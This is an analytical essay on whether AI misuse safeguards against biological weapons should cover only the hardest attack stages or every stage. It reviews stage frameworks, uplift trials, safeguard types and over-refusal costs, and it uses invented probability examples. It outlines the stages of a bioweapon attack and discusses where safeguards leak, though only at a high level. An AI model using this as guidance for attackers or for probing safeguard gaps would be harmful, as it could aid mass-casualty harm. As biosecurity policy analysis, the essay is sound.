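# Should AI misuse safeguards cover only the hardest stages of an attack, or every stage?

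## What are the stages of an attack, and what can a safeguard cover?

AI misuse safeguards are measures companies use to stop people from causing serious harm with an AI model. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the harms at issue are weapons that could kill large numbers of people and serious cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, several major developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, such as stronger filters, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk.

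An attack of that kind happens in stages. The attacker has to form the idea, settle on a plan, obtain materials, make something that works and release it. The dispute is about which of these stages a developer's safeguards should cover. Under concentrated coverage, safeguards block help only at the stages where attackers are most likely to fail, which usually means hands-on laboratory work. Under full-chain coverage, they block help at every stage, including ideas and plans.

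### How researchers divide an attack

The simplest division has two phases. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates Planning and Design from Physical Execution. In the first phase, an attacker decides to pursue a biological weapon, gathers scientific and logistical information, and in some cases designs changes to a pathogen or toxin. In the second, the attacker obtains equipment and materials, does the laboratory work and releases the product. The phases divide where the plan becomes physical, and nobody can fall ill from it before that point.

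Longer chains divide the same process into more stages. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, proposed one that starts with the intention, before any planning. As Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a malicious or misguided intention develops into an idea, and the attacker turns the idea into biological data, turns the data into something live, cultures and tests it, and finally disperses it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI model for designing proteins, uses a seven-step version that runs from intention to release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, includes a loop in the middle of the chain, where the attacker designs, builds, tests and learns from the result, then repeats the cycle.

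*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most useful addition for safeguard designers by listing the kind of obstacle an attacker meets at each stage.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Chooses an aim, reads, plans | Information |
| Acquisition | Obtains materials | Physical access, screening by suppliers |
| Enhancement | Alters the agent | Tacit knowledge |
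| Formulation | Prepares the agent for use | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Releases it | Physical and operational |
| Evasion | Avoids detection and attribution | Institutions |

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Without it, a person can read everything about a laboratory technique and still fail when they try it.

All of these diagrams simplify the work they describe. Batalis warns that steps can repeat or change order, and a failed experiment often sends the experimenter back to planning. Authors also divide the stages differently. Batalis puts research into how to carry out a release under Planning and Design, because it is information-gathering, whereas Anterola and colleagues list targeting under delivery. "Safeguards for the physical stages" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which list of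 stages they are using. A chatbot's help with laboratory work is also itself information. Leaving aside the automated laboratories that some AI systems can operate, a language model supplies no materials and does no bench work, so a safeguard "at" a stage is a rule about answers that would help with that stage.

### Bottlenecks, uplift and dual use

Suppose an amateur promises to make a three-tier wedding cake. She has to choose a design, find a recipe, buy the ingredients, bake the tiers, stack them and deliver the cake. The steps she would probably manage without help, such as finding a recipe and buying the ingredients, are non-binding stages. She is most likely to fail at stacking the soft tiers so that they stay up, which makes stacking her bottleneck stage (some writers prefer "binding stage"). An afternoon with a pastry cook would therefore improve her chances a great deal, while another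 recipe book would barely change them.

Which stage is hardest depends on the person as much as on the task. A professional baker who stacks tiers every week worries more about the drive. Attackers differ in the same way, and Anterola and colleagues sort them into four levels, from a novice with a basic scientific education to a state programme. Help with an easy stage can also remove the hard one. If a friend persuades the amateur to make a single-tier cake, she no longer has to stack anything, even though the advice came at a stage she would have completed anyway. Much of the case for covering every stage rests on this possibility.

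Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the resulting harm, from using AI in addition to other available tools. Measuring it requires a comparison with what attackers could do using those other tools alone. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Because no group worked from the internet alone, the organisers could show that the models supplied information but could not measure uplift. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, then randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and found no significant difference in the scores of their plans. Developers have long since surpassed the models tested, but the study's design, with its comparison group, is still the right one.

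Dangerous questions often look like ordinary ones, which makes safeguards harder to design. This is because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that can use the same ability to identify a harmful biological mechanism or a therapy. Blocking or declining legitimate requests is called over-refusal, and each instance is a false positive. Batalis notes that restrictions on specialised biological AI tools could hurt poorly funded researchers most, since they use such tools to reduce their need for expensive equipment and experiments.

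### The developer's tools

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists most of the available measures in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Some limit what the model knows, for instance by removing hazardous material from the training data. The debate over which stages to cover mostly concerns five others, which control what the model does with what it knows.

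With enough refusal training, a model tends to decline certain requests without any outside check. Developers train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests and helpful answers to safe ones. They may also ask people to compare answers, then reward the model for producing the kind people preferred. The Forum's main reservation is that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability.

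A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a defined category. It typically estimates the probability that a text contains harmful material and blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold the developer sets. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. Developers can write explicit rules about what they permit and train the classifier on them, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Classifiers slow answers slightly and can misapply their rules. But a developer can change a classifier's category without retraining the main model, so classifiers are a natural way to implement a decision about which stages to cover.

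With fallback, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. A scientist whose question is flagged by mistake still gets a usable answer, so false positives do less harm. Fallback protects people only if the weaker model can't give substantial help with the stage of the attack in question. The Forum's taxonomy doesn't include fallback. Its closest entry is throttling, a proposed technique that slows or degrades answers without the user's knowledge, and the Forum warns that degraded answers could seriously mislead legitimate users.

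To monitor use, the developer keeps records of each user's activity over time and searches them, with software or human reviewers, for patterns such as repeated probing of a sensitive subject. This can expose someone who is assembling information piece by piece, even when no single question would trigger a filter. Monitoring need not block anything, so scientists face fewer needless refusals, but the Forum concedes that it is hard to define abuse without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary research. The Forum also suggests that monitoring might replace some refusals, because an outright refusal may make a malicious user harder to detect.

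Trusted access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. Batalis breaks the check into three questions: whether the customer is who they claim to be, whether they have suitable credentials, and whether they have a valid need. All three take a lot of work to answer at scale. There are many research institutions, the person checking may not know a new company or a small foreign institute, and scientists change employers often.

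### The case for each strategy

The argument for covering only the hardest stages is that if attackers would have passed the easy stages anyway, a model's help there gives them little uplift. Refusing that help then removes little risk, but it still denies help to the student or vaccine researcher who asked the same question. Batalis supports part of the premise, observing that much of what a chatbot offers at the planning stage is already available in scientific publications, laboratory guides and online videos. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of AI models, describes technical execution in the build phase as often the primary barrier. Anterola and colleagues argue that the chance of completing the whole chain can be no higher than the chance of passing the hardest stage, so large gains in information may hardly change the real risk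 while the physical and practical stages stay hard.

Supporters of covering every stage can argue that a company answering questions from millions of strangers cannot tell which of them is an attacker, or where that attacker would get stuck. The bottleneck may be outside the laboratory. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three technical barriers that make attacks by lone individuals very unlikely at present: discovering a suitable virus, laboratory skill, and planning the operation. Safeguards confined to laboratory work would leave virus discovery and planning uncovered.

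The fact that information is already public is also less reassuring than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, says that AI systems can lower barriers of expertise by combining and interpreting material from the internet and tailoring advice to a particular purpose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* attributes the danger to connecting the stages, from searching and planning to troubleshooting and controlling laboratory equipment, and calls for layered safeguards across the whole system. Anterola and colleagues, who make the best argument for concentrating safeguards on the hardest stages, judge that design tools and laboratory automation are already eroding the physical and practical barriers, so any reassurance drawn from the bottleneck needs continual checking.

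This reflects a more general disagreement about attacks that require a chain of steps. Peppin and colleagues argued that an attack may remain unlikely even if language models improve access to information, because the later steps still require equipment, materials and skill. Qureshi and colleagues, relying on the mathematics in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More*, argue that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain, which raises the chance of success. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, when fewer steps are necessary, the many actors with few resources can quickly overtake the few powerful ones as the likely source of an attack.

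The Frontier Model Forum supports part of each strategy. It recommends that safeguards target specific, plausible threat scenarios, and that several layers of them address different parts of the attack chain. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how strict each layer should be. Both strategies also leave residual risk, which is the added risk from AI help that remains with safeguards in place. They differ in how much of that risk they leave and how much they hinder science.

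### Four ways of being narrow

A developer can narrow a safeguard by stage, topic, level of detail or user. A filter that blocks help with production but not planning is narrow by stage. A filter that covers only a short list of the most dangerous agents is narrow by topic, even if it applies at every stage from the first idea to the release. A developer can also narrow a safeguard by level of detail, permitting textbook explanations but refusing working instructions, or by user, answering a verified laboratory but refusing the same request from an anonymous account.

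Arguments about coverage often confuse the number of stages a safeguard covers with the range of topics it covers. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a graduate student with routine cell culture, and she complains that its filters are too broad. Covering only the hands-on laboratory stage wouldn't help her, because cell culture is part of that stage, and a filter that covered it across all of biology would still refuse her regularly. She needs a filter with a narrower topic, or trusted access. A developer that applied full-chain coverage to only a handful of biological agents, and only to detailed answers, might turn away very few scientists.

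Batalis says that two of these dimensions, topic and level of detail, are hard to set limits on, and that developers with different tolerances for risk may set different limits. Level of detail is the dimension most easily confused with stage, because questions about plans tend to be general and questions about bench work tend to be specific. But a ban on step-by-step instructions would block a detailed operational plan, which belongs to an early stage, and allow a general remark about laboratory technique, which belongs to a late one.

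## Does help with an easier stage raise the chance of an attack?

The case for covering only the hardest stages assumes that an attacker gains little from help with a stage they would probably have passed anyway. The size of that gain depends on how the chances of passing each stage combine into an overall chance of success. There are two simple models of this, and people on both sides of the dispute tend to rely on one without saying which.

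In the weakest-link model, an attacker's chance of success equals their chance of getting through the hardest stage. If that chance is 5%, the attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, regardless of the other stages. In the probabilistic chain model, any stage can end the attempt, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage.

The US government was using the second kind of model by 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security assessed bioterrorism risk by treating an attack as a sequence of events and computing probabilities for it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the numbers and rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the many steps. The example below depends even more on its assumptions, because all of its numbers are invented. It can show how the two models behave, but it can't be used to estimate how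 large the danger is.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker without AI has an 80% chance of producing a workable plan, a 60% chance of acquiring what it requires, a 5% chance of succeeding at the hands-on work and a 50% chance of managing the release. Hands-on work is the bottleneck stage. In the chain model, the attacker's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%. Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of success at planning to 95% and at hands-on work to 10%, but doesn't change the other two.

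| AI helps with | Success, weakest-link model | Success, chain model | Rise in the chain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1.2% | – |
| Planning | 5% | 1.425% | 19% |
| Hands-on work | 10% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Both | 10% | 2.85% | 138% |

In the weakest-link model, help with planning doesn't change the chance of a successful attack, because the chance of succeeding at hands-on work is still 5%. In the chain model, it raises the chance of success by 19%, because a few attackers who could have done the hands-on work but lacked a decent plan now succeed. Help with hands-on work doubles the chance of success in both models.

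In the chain model, AI without safeguards raises the risk from this attacker by 1.65 percentage points, from 1.2% to 2.85%. Blocking all help with hands-on work while allowing help with planning lowers the risk to 1.425%, only 0.225 points above the starting level, and so removes 86% of the added risk. Blocking only planning help leaves the risk at 2.4% and removes 27% of the added risk.

Those two percentages add up to more than 100 because each kind of help makes the other more useful. Planning help adds 0.225 points for an attacker who gets no help at the bench and 0.45 points for one who does. A guard on planning therefore matters less when the guard on hands-on work is strong, and more when a developer's filters let some hands-on help through.

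### How much can help at one stage achieve?

The example reflects a general limit on how much help with one stage can raise an attacker's chance of success. That chance is p × r, where p is the chance of passing the stage and r is the chance of passing all the others. Perfect help raises p to 1, so the chance of success rises from pr to at most r, which is 1/p times as large. For planning, where p is 80%, help can multiply the chance of success by at most 1.25. The limit is 1.67 for acquisition, 2 for release, and 20 for hands-on work.

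This is probably the best argument for concentrated coverage, because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Flawless planning help from a future model could raise this attacker's chance of success from 1.2% to at most 1.5%, whereas flawless help with the laboratory work could raise it to 24%. If a developer knew that attackers pass a stage four times in five, they would know without testing the model that help with that stage could multiply the chance of success per attempt by at most 1.25.

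The limits multiply, however, when a developer leaves several stages unguarded. Perfect help with planning, acquisition and release together would multiply this attacker's chances by 1/(0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about 4.2. Somebody who has to pass ten stages, each with an 80% chance, gets through all of them only about 11% of the time. Perfect help with all ten could therefore multiply the chance of success by about nine, even though help with any one of them could multiply it by at most 1.25. A developer needs to estimate the attacker's chance of getting through all the unguarded stages together, which can be low even when each stage looks easy.

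### When is the weakest-link model right?

Anterola and colleagues argued for concentrating safeguards because the chance of completing the whole chain can be no higher than the chance of passing the hardest stage. That is true in both models, since a product of numbers below 1 never exceeds the smallest of them. But it only sets an upper limit. In the weakest-link model, the attacker's chance equals that limit, but in the example the limit is 5% and the attacker's chance is 1.2%, so help with planning can raise the attacker's chance without changing the limit.

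The two models agree when every stage but one is close to certain, because multiplying by numbers near 1 changes very little. They also agree when the same ability decides every stage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attackers could do the hands-on work. If those 50 are the most capable people in the group, all of them would have planned well anyway, so planning help gets more people through the planning stage only for them to fail at the hands-on work. If the two skills are unrelated, about ten of the 50 would have failed at planning, and help gets most of those ten through. Real attackers are presumably somewhere in between, since capable people are often good at several things but many good bench scientists are poor organisers.

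Allowing for retries also brings the chain model's results closer to those of the weakest-link model. A plan is easy to redo, and someone with an 80% chance of producing a workable one has a 99% chance after three independent tries, so planning help can then add less than one percentage point. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a bad plan. An amateur who can't gains nothing from trying again, but would if an AI model pointed out the flaws.

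In the chain model, the planning help in the example raises the chance of success by 19% however hard the hands-on work is. If the chance of succeeding at the bench were one in a million instead of one in twenty, the increase would still be 19%, but the overall chance would remain tiny. Someone who says that planning help "doesn't matter" may mean that it leaves the odds unchanged, which is false in the chain model, or that the odds stay tiny, which can be true.

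### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

The discussion so far has considered only one attacker. Sandberg and Nelson, whose model both sides cite, asked whether a biological attack would more likely come from one of the many actors with few resources or one of the few with a great deal of power. They assumed that power follows a power-law distribution, meaning that weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. In their model, an actor has to pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

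Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 20% chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, and ten well-funded groups each have a 90% chance. If all of them try once and the attack has seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.13 for the amateurs and 4.8 for the groups. With three steps, it is 80 for the amateurs and about 7 for the groups. Weak actors are so unlikely to complete a long chain that their numbers can't make up for it, which is why Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the likely perpetrator is a powerful one as long as the chain stays long.

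They also found that if the steps are unequally difficult, the hardest step is the main thing limiting an actor. Supporters of concentrated coverage can cite that result, and supporters of full-chain coverage can cite the one about shorter chains, but the two results are compatible. In the invented case, the amateurs had a 20% chance of passing each of the four steps that were removed, so removing them multiplied the amateurs' chance of success by 625. If they had had an 80% chance of passing each one, removing all four would have multiplied their chance of success by about 2.4.

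This weakens the argument from Qureshi and colleagues that making several steps easier shortens the chain. They judged, subjectively by their own account, that the protein-design model ESM3 could ease four of their seven steps: design, learning from results, building and weaponisation. Even if they are right about all four, the effect depends on how hard each step was for the person in question, which a count of steps doesn't measure. On most accounts, building and weaponisation are also among the harder steps, so the example is better evidence that AI is starting to help with the hard steps than that help with the easier ones is dangerous.

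### More attempts, other bottlenecks and better plans

The 1/p limit assumes that the number of attempts, the kind of attacker, and the difficulty of the other stages all stay the same. Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and the case for covering every stage is much stronger when they are.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a study of how AI changes the risk from cyberattacks, calculates risk as the frequency of attacks times the chance of success times the harm per success. It splits frequency into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones try more often. The worked example left frequency out. To include it, assume that 1,000 attempts would happen without AI, of which 12 would succeed, and that AI help with planning leads to another 500 attempts. With no safeguards, 1,500 attempts at a 2.85% success rate give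 about 43 successes. A guard on hands-on work alone lowers the success rate to 1.425%, which gives about 21. The guard then removes about 70% of the added risk, compared with 86% when the number of attempts stays at 1,000.

Guarding planning alone does much better than before if it also prevents the extra attempts. There are then 1,000 attempts at a 2.4% success rate, which give 24 successes, and the guard removes 61% of the added risk. If planning help increases attempts by more than about 68%, guarding planning alone removes more of the added risk than guarding hands-on work alone, even though hands-on work is still the bottleneck for everyone who tries.

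Whether it is better to guard planning or hands-on work depends on which kind of help leads people to attempt an attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because of technological limitations, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This is an opinion about motives that are hard to observe. If it is right, the difficulty of the hardest stage deters would-be attackers, and help with that stage would lead more of them to try. If the 500 extra attempts come from hands-on help instead of planning help, guarding hands-on work removes 93% of the added risk. The argument favours guarding plans only if people start because they have a convincing plan, without much regard to whether they can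 carry it out. That isn't absurd, since people often begin projects they can't finish, but it is a claim about psychology that the arithmetic can't settle.

Righetti has made rough estimates for a version of this question. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It combines the number of people of each type, how many of them could make a virus, how many would fail for operational reasons, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would take off and how many people it would kill. In the main scenario, AI helps with both laboratory work and operational planning. The share of people with a science or engineering degree who could make a virus rises from about 1% to about 11%, and the share of them who would try in a given year doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Among people with doctorates in laboratory biology,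 the share who could make a virus doubles from 20% to 40%, but the share who would try doesn't change.

The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The intervals are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6%. The doubling in attempts is the most relevant result for choosing between strategies, because it is larger than the 50% increase in the worked example. But the scenario combines laboratory help with operational help, so the overall estimate can't show which of the two leads more people to try, or how much harm a safeguard on only one would prevent.

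In Righetti's figures, the bottleneck also varies widely from person to person. If p in the 1/p limit is the share of each group who could make a virus without AI, perfect laboratory help could multiply that share by up to 5 among people with biology doctorates, 100 among science graduates and 1,000 among everybody else. The remaining obstacles for people with doctorates are more likely to lie outside laboratory work, so a safeguard that covers only that work does less to stop them.

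Even a small number of specialists changes the result. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers in the worked example are instead trained biologists who plan badly. They have a 10% chance of success at planning and a 60% chance at hands-on work, with the same chances as everybody else at the other stages. AI raises their chance at planning to 40% but doesn't help them with hands-on work. Guarding hands-on work then removes 63% of the group's added risk, because AI still helps the biologists plan, and they account for most of the added risk that remains. A developer could guard each type of attacker's bottleneck, but since it can't tell who is asking, it would have to guard all of those stages for everyone, which would bring concentrated coverage closer to full-chain coverage.

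A better plan can also make the later stages easier, as the single-tier cake did for the amateur baker. In the worked example, suppose that good planning advice leads the attacker to a plan whose hands-on work they have a 10% chance of completing, instead of 5%. Planning help alone then raises their overall chance of success to 2.85%, the same level that planning and laboratory help together produced before. That is 2.4 times the starting level and nearly twice the apparent 1/p limit, and blocking all AI help with hands-on work would not prevent the increase. Planning help raises the chance of an attack in the weakest-link model too, because the advice has changed the weakest link.

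Early choices can affect the harm an attack does as well as its chance of success, and the 1/p limit applies only to the increase in that chance. In Righetti's estimates, AI help with laboratory work and operations raises expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Adding help with the discovery of new viruses, which belongs to the idea stage, could raise them to 50,000. The intervals around these estimates also span more than two orders of magnitude. For the most severe outcomes, though, the choice of what to make may matter more than any other early stage, and a developer could apply safeguards to that choice without covering the rest of planning.

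### The case that the later stages dominate

Peppin and colleagues say that how much better information changes the overall likelihood of an attack is "an open question", and they found no empirical study that connected access to information through language models with the later stages. People usually cite them for a stronger claim, that help with information doesn't matter much while the later stages stay hard.

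Qureshi and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to Peppin and colleagues, that a biological tool raises real-world risk only if it "unilaterally" affects the chain. But Peppin and colleagues don't set that condition. They recommend studying how AI interacts with the whole chain, and they warn that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as dismissing AI's potential to increase the risk. Their recommendation is closer to the chain model than to the weakest-link model.

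OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model is a clear case of weakest-link reasoning. OpenAI found that the model could help experts with the operational planning involved in reproducing a known biological threat. It still rated the risk as limited, partly because making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. In the chain model, planning help still raises the chance of an attack, but only slightly if the experts lack those skills, and experts are the people most likely to have them.

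The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed can't show which model is right, mainly because they are too small. Neither the RAND exercise, with 45 participants, nor an OpenAI study of 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates found statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving full details of the method. Suppose AI raised the share of people who produced a workable plan from 80% to 95%, as in the worked example. A trial would need roughly 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting the resulting change in completed attacks, from 1.2% to 1.425%, would take about 40,000 in each group, and nobody can run that experiment. A small study can therefore find "no significant uplift" even if AI gives planning help that matters, and the effect on the whole chain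 has to be estimated with a model.

Montague (2023) defends a much stronger version of the weakest-link view in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. The argument covers only agents that are new to the defenders and could spread across large areas. Montague argues that the hardest step by far in producing one is finding out whether an engineered organism would actually spread in the real world. On this account, computation can't replace real-world testing because spread depends mostly on the environment and very little on the organism's design. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and argues that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. Attackers can't avoid the difficulty by planning differently either, because any effort saved at this step has to be spent at another. If Montague is right,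 only highly resourced actors who intend harm could produce such an agent.

Montague uses this to challenge Sandberg and Nelson, who had acknowledged that a single much harder step might invalidate their conclusion. The challenge is partly misdirected, because Montague describes them as arguing that amateurs as a class pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they identify the powerful actor as the likelier source, with amateurs becoming likelier only as the chain gets shorter. The figure of tens of millions is also an estimate based on argument rather than measurement, and the argument leaves out smaller attacks.

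Even if AI can't help with the hardest step, that would be an odd reason to concentrate safeguards there. A safeguard at that step would have nothing to block, and safeguards at the other stages would protect against attackers who will fail anyway. Montague accepts something like this conclusion and would put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology and more into intelligence work that looks for the large footprint of a serious weapons programme. Concentrating safeguards makes most sense when one stage is much harder than the rest but AI could make it noticeably easier. Whether hands-on laboratory work is such a stage is an empirical question.

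### Do several safeguards multiply?

Supporters of full-chain coverage also argue that no single safeguard is reliable. Governments already think this way about biology, and Batalis sets out policies that intervene at different points in the process. The argument for AI is that if each safeguard fails one time in ten, two will fail together only one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. A developer could then build a strong defence from mediocre safeguards, as long as it puts one at every stage.

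Engineers who make this calculation require the safeguards to be independent. The Pirbright Institute, a British research centre that works with dangerous animal viruses, describes a method called layers of protection analysis, which came from industries such as oil and gas. Analysts work out what could cause an accident, identify the independent layers that would prevent it, estimate how likely each layer is to fail and then decide whether the site needs another. Two filters that each fail one time in ten can also fail together one time in ten if the same flaw lets requests past both. Safeguards built on the same model, or trained on similar examples, may well share flaws.

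The second condition is that the attacker must need AI help at every guarded stage. A lock on the front door and a lock on the safe multiply the protection because a burglar has to get past both, but an attacker can avoid a guard on planning help by planning without AI. In the worked example, attackers succeed at planning 80% of the time without AI, so the guard stops very few of them. By definition, the same is true of a guard on any non-binding stage. Full-chain coverage adds only non-binding stages, so guarding them doesn't multiply the protection unless the attacker couldn't complete them without AI.

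The extra guard can still be useful. The table below shows what share of the added risk different arrangements remove in the worked example, assuming the guards fail independently.

| Guards | Each fails 1 time in 10 | Each fails 3 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One on hands-on work | 78% | 60% |
| Two on hands-on work | 86% | 79% |
| One on hands-on work, one on planning | 91% | 73% |

If each safeguard fails less than about one time in five, adding a second one reduces risk more at the planning stage than at the laboratory stage. The first safeguard already blocks most of the laboratory help, and much of the remaining risk comes from planning help, which it was never meant to catch. If the safeguards fail more often than that, the second is more useful at the laboratory stage, where it can catch what the first misses. Neither arrangement comes close to the 99% reduction in risk that simple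 multiplication would suggest for two safeguards that each fail one time in ten.

Shared flaws shift the comparison in favour of wider coverage. If whatever defeats the first guard always defeats the second, a second guard on hands-on work adds nothing, and the developer again removes only 78% or 60%. A guard on each stage still removes 90% or 70%, because when both guards hold, they block both kinds of help. A developer that suspects its safeguards share weaknesses therefore has a reason to spread them across the stages, though this reason differs from the layered-defence argument.

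The gain is still modest for this attacker. Adding a perfect safeguard on planning to a perfect safeguard on hands-on work prevents about two more successes in every thousand attempts. The planning safeguard would also have to screen every question that resembles planning, and nearly all of those come from people with no interest in attacking anyone, so its value depends on how many harmless questions it blocks by mistake.

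## How sure is it that hands-on work is the bottleneck?

In the worked example, the attacker had an 80% chance of succeeding at planning and a 5% chance at hands-on work. Both numbers were invented, and swapping them would favour guarding the planning stage instead. The case for concentrated coverage therefore depends on the claim that attackers mostly fail in the laboratory and would mostly get through the earlier stages without AI. Researchers have tested parts of that claim by asking volunteers to attempt harmless versions of the work, with and without AI. Others have studied why past weapons programmes struggled.

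### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory experiment ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

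The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive in culture, joined pieces of DNA, produced a virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes, and measured genetic material. They had safety training, a four-hour lesson in using AI and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

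The main measure, which the team specified in advance, was whether participants completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Hardly anyone expected this result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, the predicted success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and had a staff member on the trial team, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

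### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the headline result. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed it nearly two times out of three. Detecting such a change reliably would take several hundred people in each group.

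The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. These results call for some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the effect on the whole sequence can't be calculated by cubing 1.4, which would give about 2.7.

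The AI group was still ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems right. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but poor evidence that the models made no difference.

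Earlier laboratory trials provide little further evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists two. An Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift. The results of a pilot with ten people tended to favour the AI group, but the pilot was far too small to be conclusive.

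The internet group's 6.6% is the closest anyone has to a measured value for the 5% in the worked example. If it were the true chance of passing the hands-on stage, perfect AI help with that stage could multiply an attacker's chances by about 15, so most of the possible uplift would come from help with hands-on work. But the figure is only a loose guide to a real attack. The organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, leaving out acquisition and not asking participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, an attacker can take more than eight weeks and work with other people.

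The trial also didn't compare stages. To identify a bottleneck, researchers would need to know how often the same people succeed at planning, acquisition and release, but Hong and colleagues measured only part of production. A high failure rate among novices in that part doesn't show that they would have passed the other stages.

### Where the AI group went wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of RAND and the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, challenges the obvious explanation that novices in the trial failed because they lacked hands-on practice. It draws on participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and concentrates on the DNA-joining task. That task begins at a computer, where participants must work out which of the available pieces will fit together and by which method.

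Some of what looked like failure at the bench came from using the wrong materials. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several sets, some right and some wrong, and the notebooks showed that a lot of them then used the wrong ones.

| AI group, DNA-joining task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
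| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

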